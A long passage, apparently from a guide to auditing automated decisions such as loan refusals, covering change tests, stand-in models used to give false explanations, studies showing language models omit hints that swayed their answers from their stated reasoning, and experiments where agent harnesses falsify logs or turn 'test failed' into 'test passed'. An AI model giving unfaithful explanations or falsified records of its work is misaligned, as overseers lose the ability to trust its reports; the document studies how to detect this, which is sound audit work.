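The whole system decided correctly in 98.9% of 60,000 synthetic cases, but the correct answers came from the same kinds of rules that it enforces. In a separate set of 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law, two people supplied the answers independently and agreed on every one. The system matched them in only 80% of these cases, while a language model matched them in 97.3%. In all 30 of the system's errors, it sent a case for review that both people would have allowed. This is the safer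 kind of error, but it takes up reviewers' time. Neither set measures how well the system detects empty prose in real company documents.

### Testing the screen against human readers

Before relying on a screen, the auditor should compare its results with people's judgments of a sample that includes both flagged and passed records. In an invented example, the screen flags 200 of a lender's 1,000 refusals, and readers judge 50 of the flagged records and 100 of the other 800.

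| Screen's verdict | All records | Records read | Found hollow | Estimated hollow in all | Estimated not hollow in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| Passed | 800 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 40 | 760 |

The screen flags an estimated 160 of the 200 hollow records and misses 40, a miss rate of 20%. It also wrongly flags 40 of the 800 other records, a false alarm rate of 5%. If the auditor had read only the flagged records, she would have learned that 80% of them were hollow, but nothing about the 40 the screen missed. The number of flags matches the number of hollow records because there are as many false alarms as misses, but 80 records are still misclassified.

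The number of missed records is uncertain. Five hollow records in a sample of 100 give a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, or 17 to 89 of the 800. If the estimate for the flagged records is right, the screen could be catching from 64% to 90% of the hollow records. The auditor would have to read more of the records that passed to narrow that range.

If only 1% of a million records were hollow, a screen with the same error rates would flag 8,000 hollow records and 49,500 sound ones. Only about one in seven flagged records would be hollow, so an organisation that automatically rejected every flagged record would mostly reject sound ones.

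A single accuracy figure can hide how often each kind of error occurs. Asgari and colleagues describe a set of generated questions that caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. The questions would be 89% accurate if nine in ten of the reports tested were flawed, but only 52% accurate, barely better than chance, if half were.

High agreement is misleading when there is little to find, just as it is between two readers who flag almost nothing. Brandes used a keyword search to check part of the grading of his platform statements, and the search agreed with the grades in 93 of 95 places. Only two places contained anything to find, and the search missed one of them, the word "suspected". It also wrongly flagged the word "complaints".

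The people who read the sample should not see the screen's results first. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues fixed all the systems' answers before the human annotators began, and did not show them to the annotators. The auditor can do the same. If she uses some of the labelled records to improve the questions or choose a threshold, she should keep the rest for the final test.

She also has to repeat the test whenever the lender changes its templates, its grader or the questions. Asgari and colleagues found that having a language model tidy up the questions could ruin them. After a model revised one good set, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Models also deleted useful questions because they seemed vague. Of 186 deleted questions, 78 had caught a flaw that no other question caught, and only two had ever rejected a correct text.

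## Testing whether the stated reason produced the decision

Records B and C read alike, so an auditor has to test the stated reason to find out whether affordability or the postcode led to a refusal. Some tests require only the record and the documents it cites, while others require the files of other applicants or access to the lender's system.

### Applying the stated rule again

Re-derivation needs the least access. The auditor applies the rule cited in the record to the data listed there and compares her result with the recorded outcome. For record B, she divides €989 by €2,150 and gets 46%. Policy 3.2 sets a limit of 40% for this loan, so her result is a refusal. Record C gives the same result. For record D, policy 3.2 allows 50% for this type of loan, so her result is an approval, which contradicts the recorded refusal.

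She has to take the limit from the policy, because if she used the 40% written in record D, she would repeat the lender's mistake and arrive at a refusal. She cannot re-derive the decision in record A, because the record gives neither a rule nor a figure.

A mismatch proves that the record does not account for the outcome. Somebody may have misapplied the rule, as in record D, or the record may leave out a second rule that would explain the result. A match proves only that the stated reason would have been enough to justify the outcome, as in record C, where the applicant was over the limit.

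A recalculated score that matches the recorded one does not confirm that the data was correct either. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a fraud-detection system that scores a transaction at 0.62 for risk because it reads out-of-date data. With correct data the score would be 0.85, high enough for a human review. Repeating the calculation from the recorded data will give 0.62 again.

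Re-derivation works best for systems that follow written rules. Solozobov rated four kinds of system on whether they produce each of six kinds of evidence without extra tools. Rule-based systems produce five, models combined with rules produce three, a trained model with a human reviewer produces one, and groups of AI agents produce none. These ratings are his own judgments, not measurements, but the order makes sense because a trained model has no policy document that states where the limit is. An auditor can rerun a scoring model and confirm that it returns 512 again without learning why the applicant scored 512.

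### What one applicant cannot find out

The applicant in case C has only her own refusal as evidence. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020) proves that this is not enough to detect a false explanation. It compares the lender to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives some other reason.

To carry out the deception, the lender first makes the decision with its real system, which uses the postcode. It then builds a stand-in model that uses only acceptable facts and also refuses this applicant, and it explains the stand-in instead. The explanation fits both her data and the outcome. A stand-in always exists because it has to match only one decision. Half of all possible yes-or-no models based on the acceptable facts would refuse her, since each model that refuses her has an exact opposite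 that accepts her.

Standard explanation tools offer no protection if the lender controls them. LIME, for example, explains a single decision by varying the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. A lender can run such a tool on the stand-in model and get a reasonable explanation of that model instead of the one that made the decision.

Comparing several decisions can expose a false reason. If a bouncer says he turned a man away for wearing white shoes but lets in other people with white shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan look for an "incoherent pair", two people who match on every fact the system may legitimately use but get different outcomes. One such pair proves that the system used something other than those facts.

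Exact matches are rare in real files, but an auditor can look for a weaker contradiction. Suppose she finds 14 applicants whom the lender approved for the same type of loan even though their repayments took more than 46% of income. Exceeding the 40% limit then cannot be the whole reason for the refusals. The lender may have an innocent explanation, such as a documented exception for applicants with a guarantor, and she should ask for it.

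To see how hard incoherent pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 bank clients by 24 features. They took 50 profiles at a time and replaced four sensitive features (employment, sex/status, age, and being a foreigner) with those of other clients. Replacing all four changed the predicted credit risk in 4.25% of cases on average, while replacing only sex/status changed it in 0.27%.

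If each pair has a probability p of revealing the use of a sensitive feature, the probability that n pairs all fail to reveal it is:

(1 − p)^n

To bring this below 1%, a tester needs 107 pairs when p is 4.25%, and 1,704 when p is 0.27%. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, 160 and 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9% confidence, not the 99% they state. Either way, no ordinary applicant could submit that many applications, and a lender could block anyone who tried. Even a long search that finds nothing does not prove that the system ignores the feature, because the feature's influence may be smaller than the tester assumed.

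### Changing one fact at a time

An auditor with access to the system can create her own pairs. In a change test, she resubmits an application with one fact altered to see whether the outcome changes. She first alters the fact in the stated reason, raising the applicant's income from €2,150 to €2,600 so that repayments take 38% of it. If affordability decided the case, the system should now approve the loan. She then restores the income and changes something the record does not mention, such as the postcode. This time the outcome should stay the same.

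| How the system decides | Original application | Income raised | Postcode changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses above 40% of income (B and D) | Refused | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| Refuses certain postcodes (C) | Refused | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| Refuses on either ground | Refused | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Refuses only if both apply | Refused | Approved | Approved | Approved |

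Both changes expose record C. Record D passes because the system applied the 40% limit it reported, so the auditor also needs re-derivation.

The last two rows show why she should try all the combinations. If either ground is enough for a refusal, raising the income doesn't change the decision, so the affordability reason looks false even though it was enough by itself. If the system enforces the limit only in certain postcodes, raising the income produces an approval. An auditor who stopped there would accept the stated reason and miss the postcode's part in the decision.

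The altered application also has to make sense. If the form asks for both monthly and annual income, the auditor has to change both, or the system may refuse the application because the figures conflict. The values should be realistic too. When Le Merrer and Trédan put random values in one sensitive feature, the result changed in 8.09% of cases, more than with values from real clients. But they warn that a company might recognise such artificial profiles as tests and treat them differently from real applications.

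An auditor who sees only the outcome can miss a smaller influence that the scores would reveal. Suppose the applicant scored 512 and needed 600. Changing her postcode raises her score to 560, so the system still refuses her, but the same 48 points would get someone who scored 570 approved. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a similar approach to test a language model that decides on mortgages. It compares applicants with names associated with Black and White people, and measures both the model's decision and how strongly the model favours approval over denial.

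Language models can also give different answers to the same application. If a model refuses an applicant 90% of the time, two identical submissions will get different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A single changed outcome is therefore weak evidence that the change to the application caused it. The auditor has to submit each version repeatedly, or test many applicants and see whether the outcomes change mostly in one direction.

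### Searching for facts the record leaves out

A postcode is an obvious detail to test, but an application may contain hundreds of details. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for the ones that affect the decision. One language model reads 30 sample applications and lists facts that might matter. Software then writes two versions of each application, such as one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and the model under test evaluates both.

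Arcuschin and colleagues count the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Random differences should go in both directions about equally often, so a clear imbalance suggests that the fact affects the decision. They report a hidden influence if the imbalance is statistically significant and the model cites the fact as a consideration in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications.

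| Fact changed in the loan applications | Models with a hidden influence | Difference in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8, in favour of women |
| Proficiency in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8, in favour of proficient applicants |
| Tone of the application | 2 | 3.3 and 4.4, in favour of a formal tone |
| Race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0, in favour of minorities |
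| Religion | 1 | 3.7, in favour of minority religions |

The result for religion resembles record C. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of an application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described her debt as an insurmountable problem when explaining the rejection, but as outweighed by her creditworthiness when explaining the approval. Across all cases where the sentence about religion changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

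These influences are so small that testing one refusal would rarely reveal them. A difference of 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications means that about 90 more changed in one direction than in the other.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain facts. The software found 34 of the 40 hidden instructions and correctly flagged none of the 40 cases in which the model stated its preference openly. But it can only find influences that the first model suggests. Rewriting an application can also change more than intended, and a quality check removed 42% of the suggested facts for this reason. A hidden influence may be legitimate, so a person still has to judge each result. The seven models date from 2025, and a lender would have to run the test on the model it uses now.

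### Reasons written by the deciding model

When a language model explains its own decision, the explanation is also generated text. The model has learned from human writing what a credible reason for a refusal looks like, and it can produce one whether or not that reason affected its decision. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), three models decided whether database entries referred to the same thing and explained which details had mattered. None used a principled method to work out each detail's influence. Methods that derive an explanation from outside the model were much more reliable but required more computation.

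Asking for a reason can also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which asking models for an explanation made their answers less accurate. An auditor running a change test should therefore give the model the lender's exact instructions, including any request for a reason.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models test questions containing misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the cues regularly changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

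Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then repeated the questions with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, he counted the hint as an influence. He then used another language model to check the written reasoning for an acknowledgment that the answer depended on the hint. This is a change test in which the researcher knows which fact changed the outcome.

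| Hint | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

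The sixth hint, a change in the order of the options, influenced too few answers to include in this comparison. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their size did not explain the difference.

These rates depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. Under a second grading method, the overall rate was 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the earlier study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his standard for an acknowledgement was broader, and the model itself may have changed. A lender therefore cannot apply a published rate to its own system. The tests also used exam questions, which have little in common with loan applications.

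For decision records, the most important finding is that models often mention the hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. They write the reasoning first, and a lender may keep only the answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Young's instruction to select one option may account for part of this gap, because it gave the models little reason to explain their choice in the answer. Even so, a lender that can store the full reasoning should do so, because it may contain the only mention of a fact that influenced the decision.

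Counting acknowledgements has a further weakness, because a model that mentioned every fact every time would get a perfect score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an explanation should mention a fact if, and only if, that fact changes the decision. Suppose an auditor changes the postcode in 100 applications, and the outcome changes in 20. The model mentions the postcode in ten of those 20 cases, an acknowledgement rate of 50%. If it also mentions the postcode in ten of the other 80, the correlation between influence and mention is:

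(10 × 70 − 10 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 0.375

If it mentions the postcode in 40 of the other 80, the acknowledgement rate is still 50%, but the correlation falls to zero. A mention would then give the applicant no information about whether her postcode mattered. The researchers also use this standard to reward models during training.

When a model states what would have changed the outcome, such as repayments of €860 a month, an auditor can submit the application with that change and see whether the outcome changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that altered their own decisions. It also found that one way of prompting the models produced explanations that involved fewer changes and were closer to human reasoning, but were less accurate about the model, so auditors can't assume that a convincing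 explanation is faithful.

Researchers can also test the reasoning text by regenerating parts of it and seeing how the decision changes. *Thought Branches* (2025) used this resampling method to study how the model Qwen3-8B decides which job applicants to interview. Resampling can identify which written considerations affect the decision, but testing for an influence that never appears in the text requires changing the job application. According to the paper, models' reasoning almost never mentions the influence of a candidate's ethnicity or gender.

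### Recording reasons at the time

Courts distrust reasons that officials supply after a decision. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives a technical argument for the same caution. It describes two hypothetical AI agents investigating a database failure. Both check the program that accepts connections, one because it is working through a standard list and the other because an error message pointed there. Their logs show identical actions and results, so nobody can later tell from the logs why each agent made the check.

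The same thing can happen at the lender. One employee asks for a bank statement because the policy requires it for every self-employed applicant, and another because a payslip looks altered. If neither writes down the reason, their files look the same. Vispute and Kadam argue that reconstructing the reason later is sometimes possible, because a model's messages may contain it, but too unreliable to depend on, because the model may leave the reason out or invent one.

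A reason recorded promptly can still be false. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent can write a coherent story that does not match how it decided, or record empty phrases. They reply that doctors' notes and judges' opinions are also written by the people who made the decisions, and are still useful. The comparison is a good reason to keep the model's account, but not to accept it without testing it.

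Solozobov argues that such an account needs an external anchor, because a model may cite a constraint that had no effect on its output. He would tie each stated reason to something a predictable program did, such as running a check. At the lender, the program that compares 46% with the 40% limit could write its own result into the record and block the loan. The entry would prove that the check ran and that the applicant failed it, but not that she would otherwise have got the loan, since a scoring model might also have refused her because of her postcode.

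Vispute and Kadam compare an agent's account with logs of its actions that the agent cannot alter. In one case an agent reported a search in Montreal, but its actual request named Ashburn. This comparison does not test why the agent acted as it did.

To allow a change test later, the lender has to keep the explanation along with the application exactly as the system received it, the versions of the model and the policy, the instructions given to any language model, and the score and threshold.

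### Decisions that nobody can run again

Even a well-kept file is of limited use if the system that made the decision no longer exists. If version 7 of the scoring model refused the applicant and the lender now runs version 9, a change test on version 9 provides little evidence about the old decision. The lender can archive each version, or run a few change tests on a sample of refusals each day and store the results.

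A lender that rents its model from another company may be unable to do either. The supplier can update the model without notice, and Young could not rule out that this had happened to DeepSeek-R1 between the two studies. Solozobov adds that a customer cannot force a supplier to reveal a model's reasoning or the checks it performs.

Nobody can rerun human judgment either. If an employee overrode the system and refused a loan, she may remember the case when the auditor shows it to her again, or she may have changed her mind. The record can include this, as Brandes asks, but including it does not test the reason. An auditor can randomly assign many employees versions of a file with different postcodes, much as campaign groups test for discrimination by sending similar people to the same nightclub. If refusal rates differ by postcode, the auditor has evidence about how the lender's staff treat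 postcodes, but not about why this employee refused this applicant.

### Proving which model the explanation describes

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that cryptography could prevent a company from explaining a stand-in model instead of the one that made the decision. They compare the idea to existing proofs of ownership for files in remote storage and leave the design to future research.

A lender could publish a digital fingerprint of its model before making any decisions. With each refusal, it would supply a mathematical proof that the model with this fingerprint produced both the outcome and the explanation. An auditor could check the proof without seeing the model, so the lender could keep its trade secrets.

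A proof that the same model made the decision and wrote the explanation would stop the lender from swapping models, but it would not make every explanation faithful. If a language model refused the applicant because of her postcode and then wrote about affordability, the proof would still be valid. The auditor would still need to change the postcode and see whether the decision changed.

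## Checking records and approvals against independent evidence

Rerunning a scoring system can expose a false reason for a refusal, but it cannot show whether an employee opened the applicant's file before approving the refusal, or whether the lender kept a record of every refusal. To check such past events, an auditor needs evidence that the lender did not write.

### Why reading the record more carefully does not help

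Suppose a record lists a credit officer as having reviewed a refusal at 10:14 on 5 October. She may have read the file for six minutes and agreed, or the software may have filled in her name and the time without anyone opening the file. The record would be the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the record has to give the same verdict in both. Either verdict, "reviewed" or "not reviewed", would be wrong in one of them.

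Zhao and colleagues prove that in such a case a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable". The auditor needs another record that would differ between the two histories. For example, the document store's log would show whether anyone opened the file.

Most falsified records are probably imperfect, so a careful reader might notice something wrong. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often readers do so with the records of coding agents. These records come from the harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its commands. In each of 115 records, they removed, changed or added one item, then asked readers whether each copy had been altered.

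| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Before using the altered copies, Dai and colleagues confirmed that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one better than chance. Clumsier falsifications would be easier to spot.

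The models had to quote the passages they relied on and state whether each rested on anything besides the agent's own words. They overestimated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who uses a language model to read records should therefore use a separate program to trace the source of each quotation.

### Fixing the claim before looking at the evidence

Zhao and colleagues want four things settled before anyone opens a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Otherwise, an organisation could defend almost any claim by deciding afterwards what it meant. They adapted this approach from financial auditing, where an auditor checks that suitable criteria exist and that evidence can be obtained before accepting a job.

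They illustrate the method with an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The lender might similarly claim that "a credit officer reviews every refusal".

| What to fix | The email agent | The lender |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy P-7, version 3: a person must approve the recipient and the attachment before sending | An officer must open the applicant's file and confirm the refusal before the letter goes out |
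| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 | All refusal letters sent in October 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, the authorisation server's log of approvals, the mail gateway's delivery log | The lender's decision records, the hosting company's log of opened files, the mailing contractor's list of letters |
| Rule for a verdict | The three verdicts below | The same |

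The rewritten claim about emails is narrower than the firm's slogan, so a customer who had read only the slogan might have expected more. The claim leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one action within the scope broke the policy. If the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record where the missing item should appear must be complete for that period. The verdict is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each one followed the policy. In all other cases the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

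One exception thus contradicts a claim about "every" refusal, while supporting the claim requires evidence about all of them. This is logically right, but it gives a lender that missed one review in 1,000 the same verdict as one that missed 600. Zhao and colleagues leave sampling and materiality aside. An auditor should report the number of exceptions along with the verdict.

### Four emails and three verdicts

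The firm first shows its auditor the agent's settings, which include an approval step. The settings do not show what the agent sent, so they cannot resolve the claim about March. The auditor then looks at individual emails.

| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11. The gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later | The email met the policy |
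| Second | The agent's log contains a confirmation by a user in the chat window. The server's complete log contains no approval | Contradicts the claim |
| Third | No approval in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account. The agent's log has no entry for it, and the server has no matching approval | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

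The second email matters most for human approval. Somebody apparently clicked "confirm", and the agent recorded it, so a completeness check on the agent's log would find an approval. But the policy required an approval issued by the authorisation server for this recipient and this attachment, and the server had issued none. The auditor can report that the email broke the policy, but not that the user did not intend to send it.

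In the third case, Zhao and colleagues report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping, not as a violation, because the log may have contained the missing approval. A dishonest firm could easily exploit this by losing inconvenient logs, which is a good reason to report the loss as prominently as a violation.

The case is a teaching example, and nobody has tested the method on real claims. The method's proofs also assume that the agent may leave actions out of its log but never adds false ones, and that the teams who run the server and the gateway write accurate records. The first assumption is too strong for decision records, since a lender's software can log a review that never happened as easily as it can omit a real one.

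### Why an intact log can be incomplete

The agent's log in the fourth case had a valid digital signature and an unbroken hash chain. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later edits entry 57, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 58, and a program that checks the chain detects the mismatch.

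The chain can link only entries that were logged. If the agent sends four emails and its software logs three, those three still form a valid chain. A party that controls the whole log can also delete an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. If an outsider had copied one of those later fingerprints before the change, the copy would expose the deletion, but it would not reveal an email that the software never logged.

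Dai and colleagues tested a harness with a hash chain over its own record. They made the harness falsify the record, omitting the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

They also kept a second log outside the harness, which captured every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. They then compared this log with the harness's own record. An item found only in the outside log was an omission, and an item found only in the harness's record was an invention or a change. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and its search for invented material raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

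The outside log also revealed accidental omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one command at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked some of the model's commands in 19 of 28 runs, though each record looked orderly.

The experiment covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so its detection rates do not apply to loan records, but the comparison in both directions does. Suppose the contractor lists 1,000 refusal letters for October and the lender holds 1,000 decision records. The totals match, but the auditor compares reference numbers and finds 12 letters with no record and 12 records with no letter. The auditor traces letters to records to test coverage, and records to letters to test whether the recorded refusals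 happened.

### How independent the second record has to be

A second record is useful only if the decider cannot shape what goes into it. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed "test failed" to "test passed" before sending the result to the model. The outside log of messages stored the false result because that was what the harness had sent. Only the log of programs revealed the change, in all 11 runs with a failed test to hide, because the test program had reported an error when it ended.

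The mailing contractor's copy of a refusal letter has the same limitation. It proves that the lender told the applicant about the 46%, but not that the 46% decided the case. For record C, a more useful source would be a hosting company's log of which programs ran. If the affordability program did not run until after the refusal, affordability cannot have been the reason. If it ran beforehand but the system did not use the result, the log would not show that the stated reason was false, and the auditor would have to test the system itself.

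Records can also be more or less independent. In the email case, different teams run the three logs, but all three belong to the same firm, and a determined manager could pressure every team to alter its log. Dai and colleagues faced the same objection, because whoever operates the outside log could rewrite it. They obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched. The lender's nearest equivalents are records held by the credit bureau, the mailing contractor and the applicants, which may contain mistakes but which the lender cannot edit.

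A second log duplicates applicants' personal data, so Zhao and colleagues recommend storing only the fields that the verdict requires. To test whether an officer opened a file, the auditor needs the reference number, the account and the time, but no financial details.

### What a signature proves about a review

Human approval is probably the easiest component to fill in without doing the work, because it takes only a name and a click. Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. In many companies, a manager checks monthly figures for unexpected differences and signs off. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, warned in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that checking that somebody signed off on such a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works.

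The board's staff issued the alert after inspections of 309 audits. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls. Those failures had several causes, so the figure does not measure how many auditors relied on signatures. The alert is guidance and creates no new rules.

It tells auditors to examine how the review is designed and what the reviewer did. Most of its points apply to a review of loan refusals.

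| What the auditor examines | For the lender's reviews |
|---|---|
| Whether the review addresses the risk | Does the officer check which limit applies to this loan, or only the arithmetic? |
| What leads the reviewer to investigate | How large a gap between the payslips and the stated income makes her stop? |
| How she investigates and resolves a difference | Whom did she ask, and what did she change? |
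| Her competence and authority | Does she know policy 3.2, and may she reverse a refusal? |
| How often and when she reviews | Does she see the case before the letter goes out? |
| The information she uses | Does her screen show the payslips, or only a score of 512? |

The last question is easy to overlook. Even a conscientious officer cannot discover that the income figure is wrong if she sees only the score and the words "affordability: failed". The PCAOB also expects the auditor to test whether the reports the reviewer relies on are complete and accurate.

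In the alert's worked example, each branch of a company compares its expenses with last year's and with the forecast, and discusses large differences with the finance director. The auditor obtains the same figures, repeats the comparison for selected months, and checks whether she finds the same differences. She also reads summaries of the meetings and follows up on any corrections. The lender's auditor could take 20 reviewed refusals, review them herself, and compare her objections with the officer's. If she finds three wrong limits and the officer found none, the officer's signatures are very weak evidence that the refusals were properly reviewed.

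The PCAOB adds that an auditor may not conclude that a control works merely because she found no errors in the accounts. A month without a wrong refusal may only mean that the scoring system made no mistakes for the officer to catch.

### Watching the work behind a checklist

The most direct way to test a completed checklist is to watch the work it records. Surgical teams go through a safety checklist before the first incision to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. A hypothetical hospital might have a completed ten-item checklist for each of 50 operations, while observers in the operating room see the teams carry out an average of only six items per operation.

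The teams would not necessarily have lied. A nurse who hears the team confirm the patient's name may honestly tick a box marked "checklist done". An auditor who read only the forms could not discover the four missing items, because every form would be complete.

A lender can observe credit officers in a similar way, with their knowledge, by sitting beside them or recording their screens. People usually take more care when somebody is watching, so a poor result under observation is stronger evidence than a good one.

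### Cigna's reviews at 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna reviewed some medical claims. A system called PxDx checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off on it. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials at a time in ten seconds.

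Even without the timing data, the number of claims limits how long each review could have taken. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Several states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records.

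Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna later said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Its lawyers called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

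Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) shows how much can depend on who keeps the records. Cigna argued that it had not used PxDx to process the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but produced no evidence of this, so the judge accepted Cigna's account and removed the three from the part of the case about PxDx.

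A judge has to decide between the parties on the evidence they bring. An auditor using Zhao and colleagues' method, however, would first ask whether Cigna's file of letters was complete, because the conclusion depends on something being absent from that file. Without an outside record of which claims went through PxDx, she would have to answer "undecidable".

The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge let claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly proceed for at least some plaintiffs. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. Cigna (2025)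 then filed an answer denying that it broke the law or that PxDx is an "algorithm". Most recently, on 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

### What speed and agreement can show

A short review may be enough if the only question is whether a procedure appears on a list, and a person could then reasonably approve 50 identical cases together. The 1.2-second figure is damaging because patients received signed letters saying that their care was not "medically necessary", which suggests that a doctor had considered each patient. The auditor should therefore compare the review time with the work that the record or policy describes. A two-second review, for example, cannot have included reading three payslips and a credit file.

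A long review time proves even less, because an officer can open a file and leave it unread. Timestamps can also make a real review look rushed, for example when she reads ten files in the morning and confirms all ten at noon. A log of which documents she opened is better evidence than the time she confirmed the decision, although it cannot show what she understood.

Auditors can also check how often reviewers override the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that job-centre staff changed the category a computer had assigned to an unemployed person in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. In Spain, a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that police officers kept the risk rating from VioGén, a system for domestic violence cases, about 95% of the time.

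Such figures raise a suspicion but do not prove that the reviews were empty, because a reviewer should agree with a system that is right. Suppose a credit officer has confirmed 500 refusals and overridden none, and a careful officer would catch 80% of wrong refusals. If 1% of the system's refusals are wrong, a careful officer would override about four of the 500 on average, and the chance of overriding none is (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)^500, or about 2%. If only 0.1% are wrong, that chance is 67%. To interpret the override rate, the auditor needs a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong, for instance from reading a sample.

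Successful appeals are another possible source of evidence. A second ProPublica report quotes a congressional committee chair as saying that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. These were not PxDx denials. The people who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so the error rate among all the refusals could be much lower than 80%.

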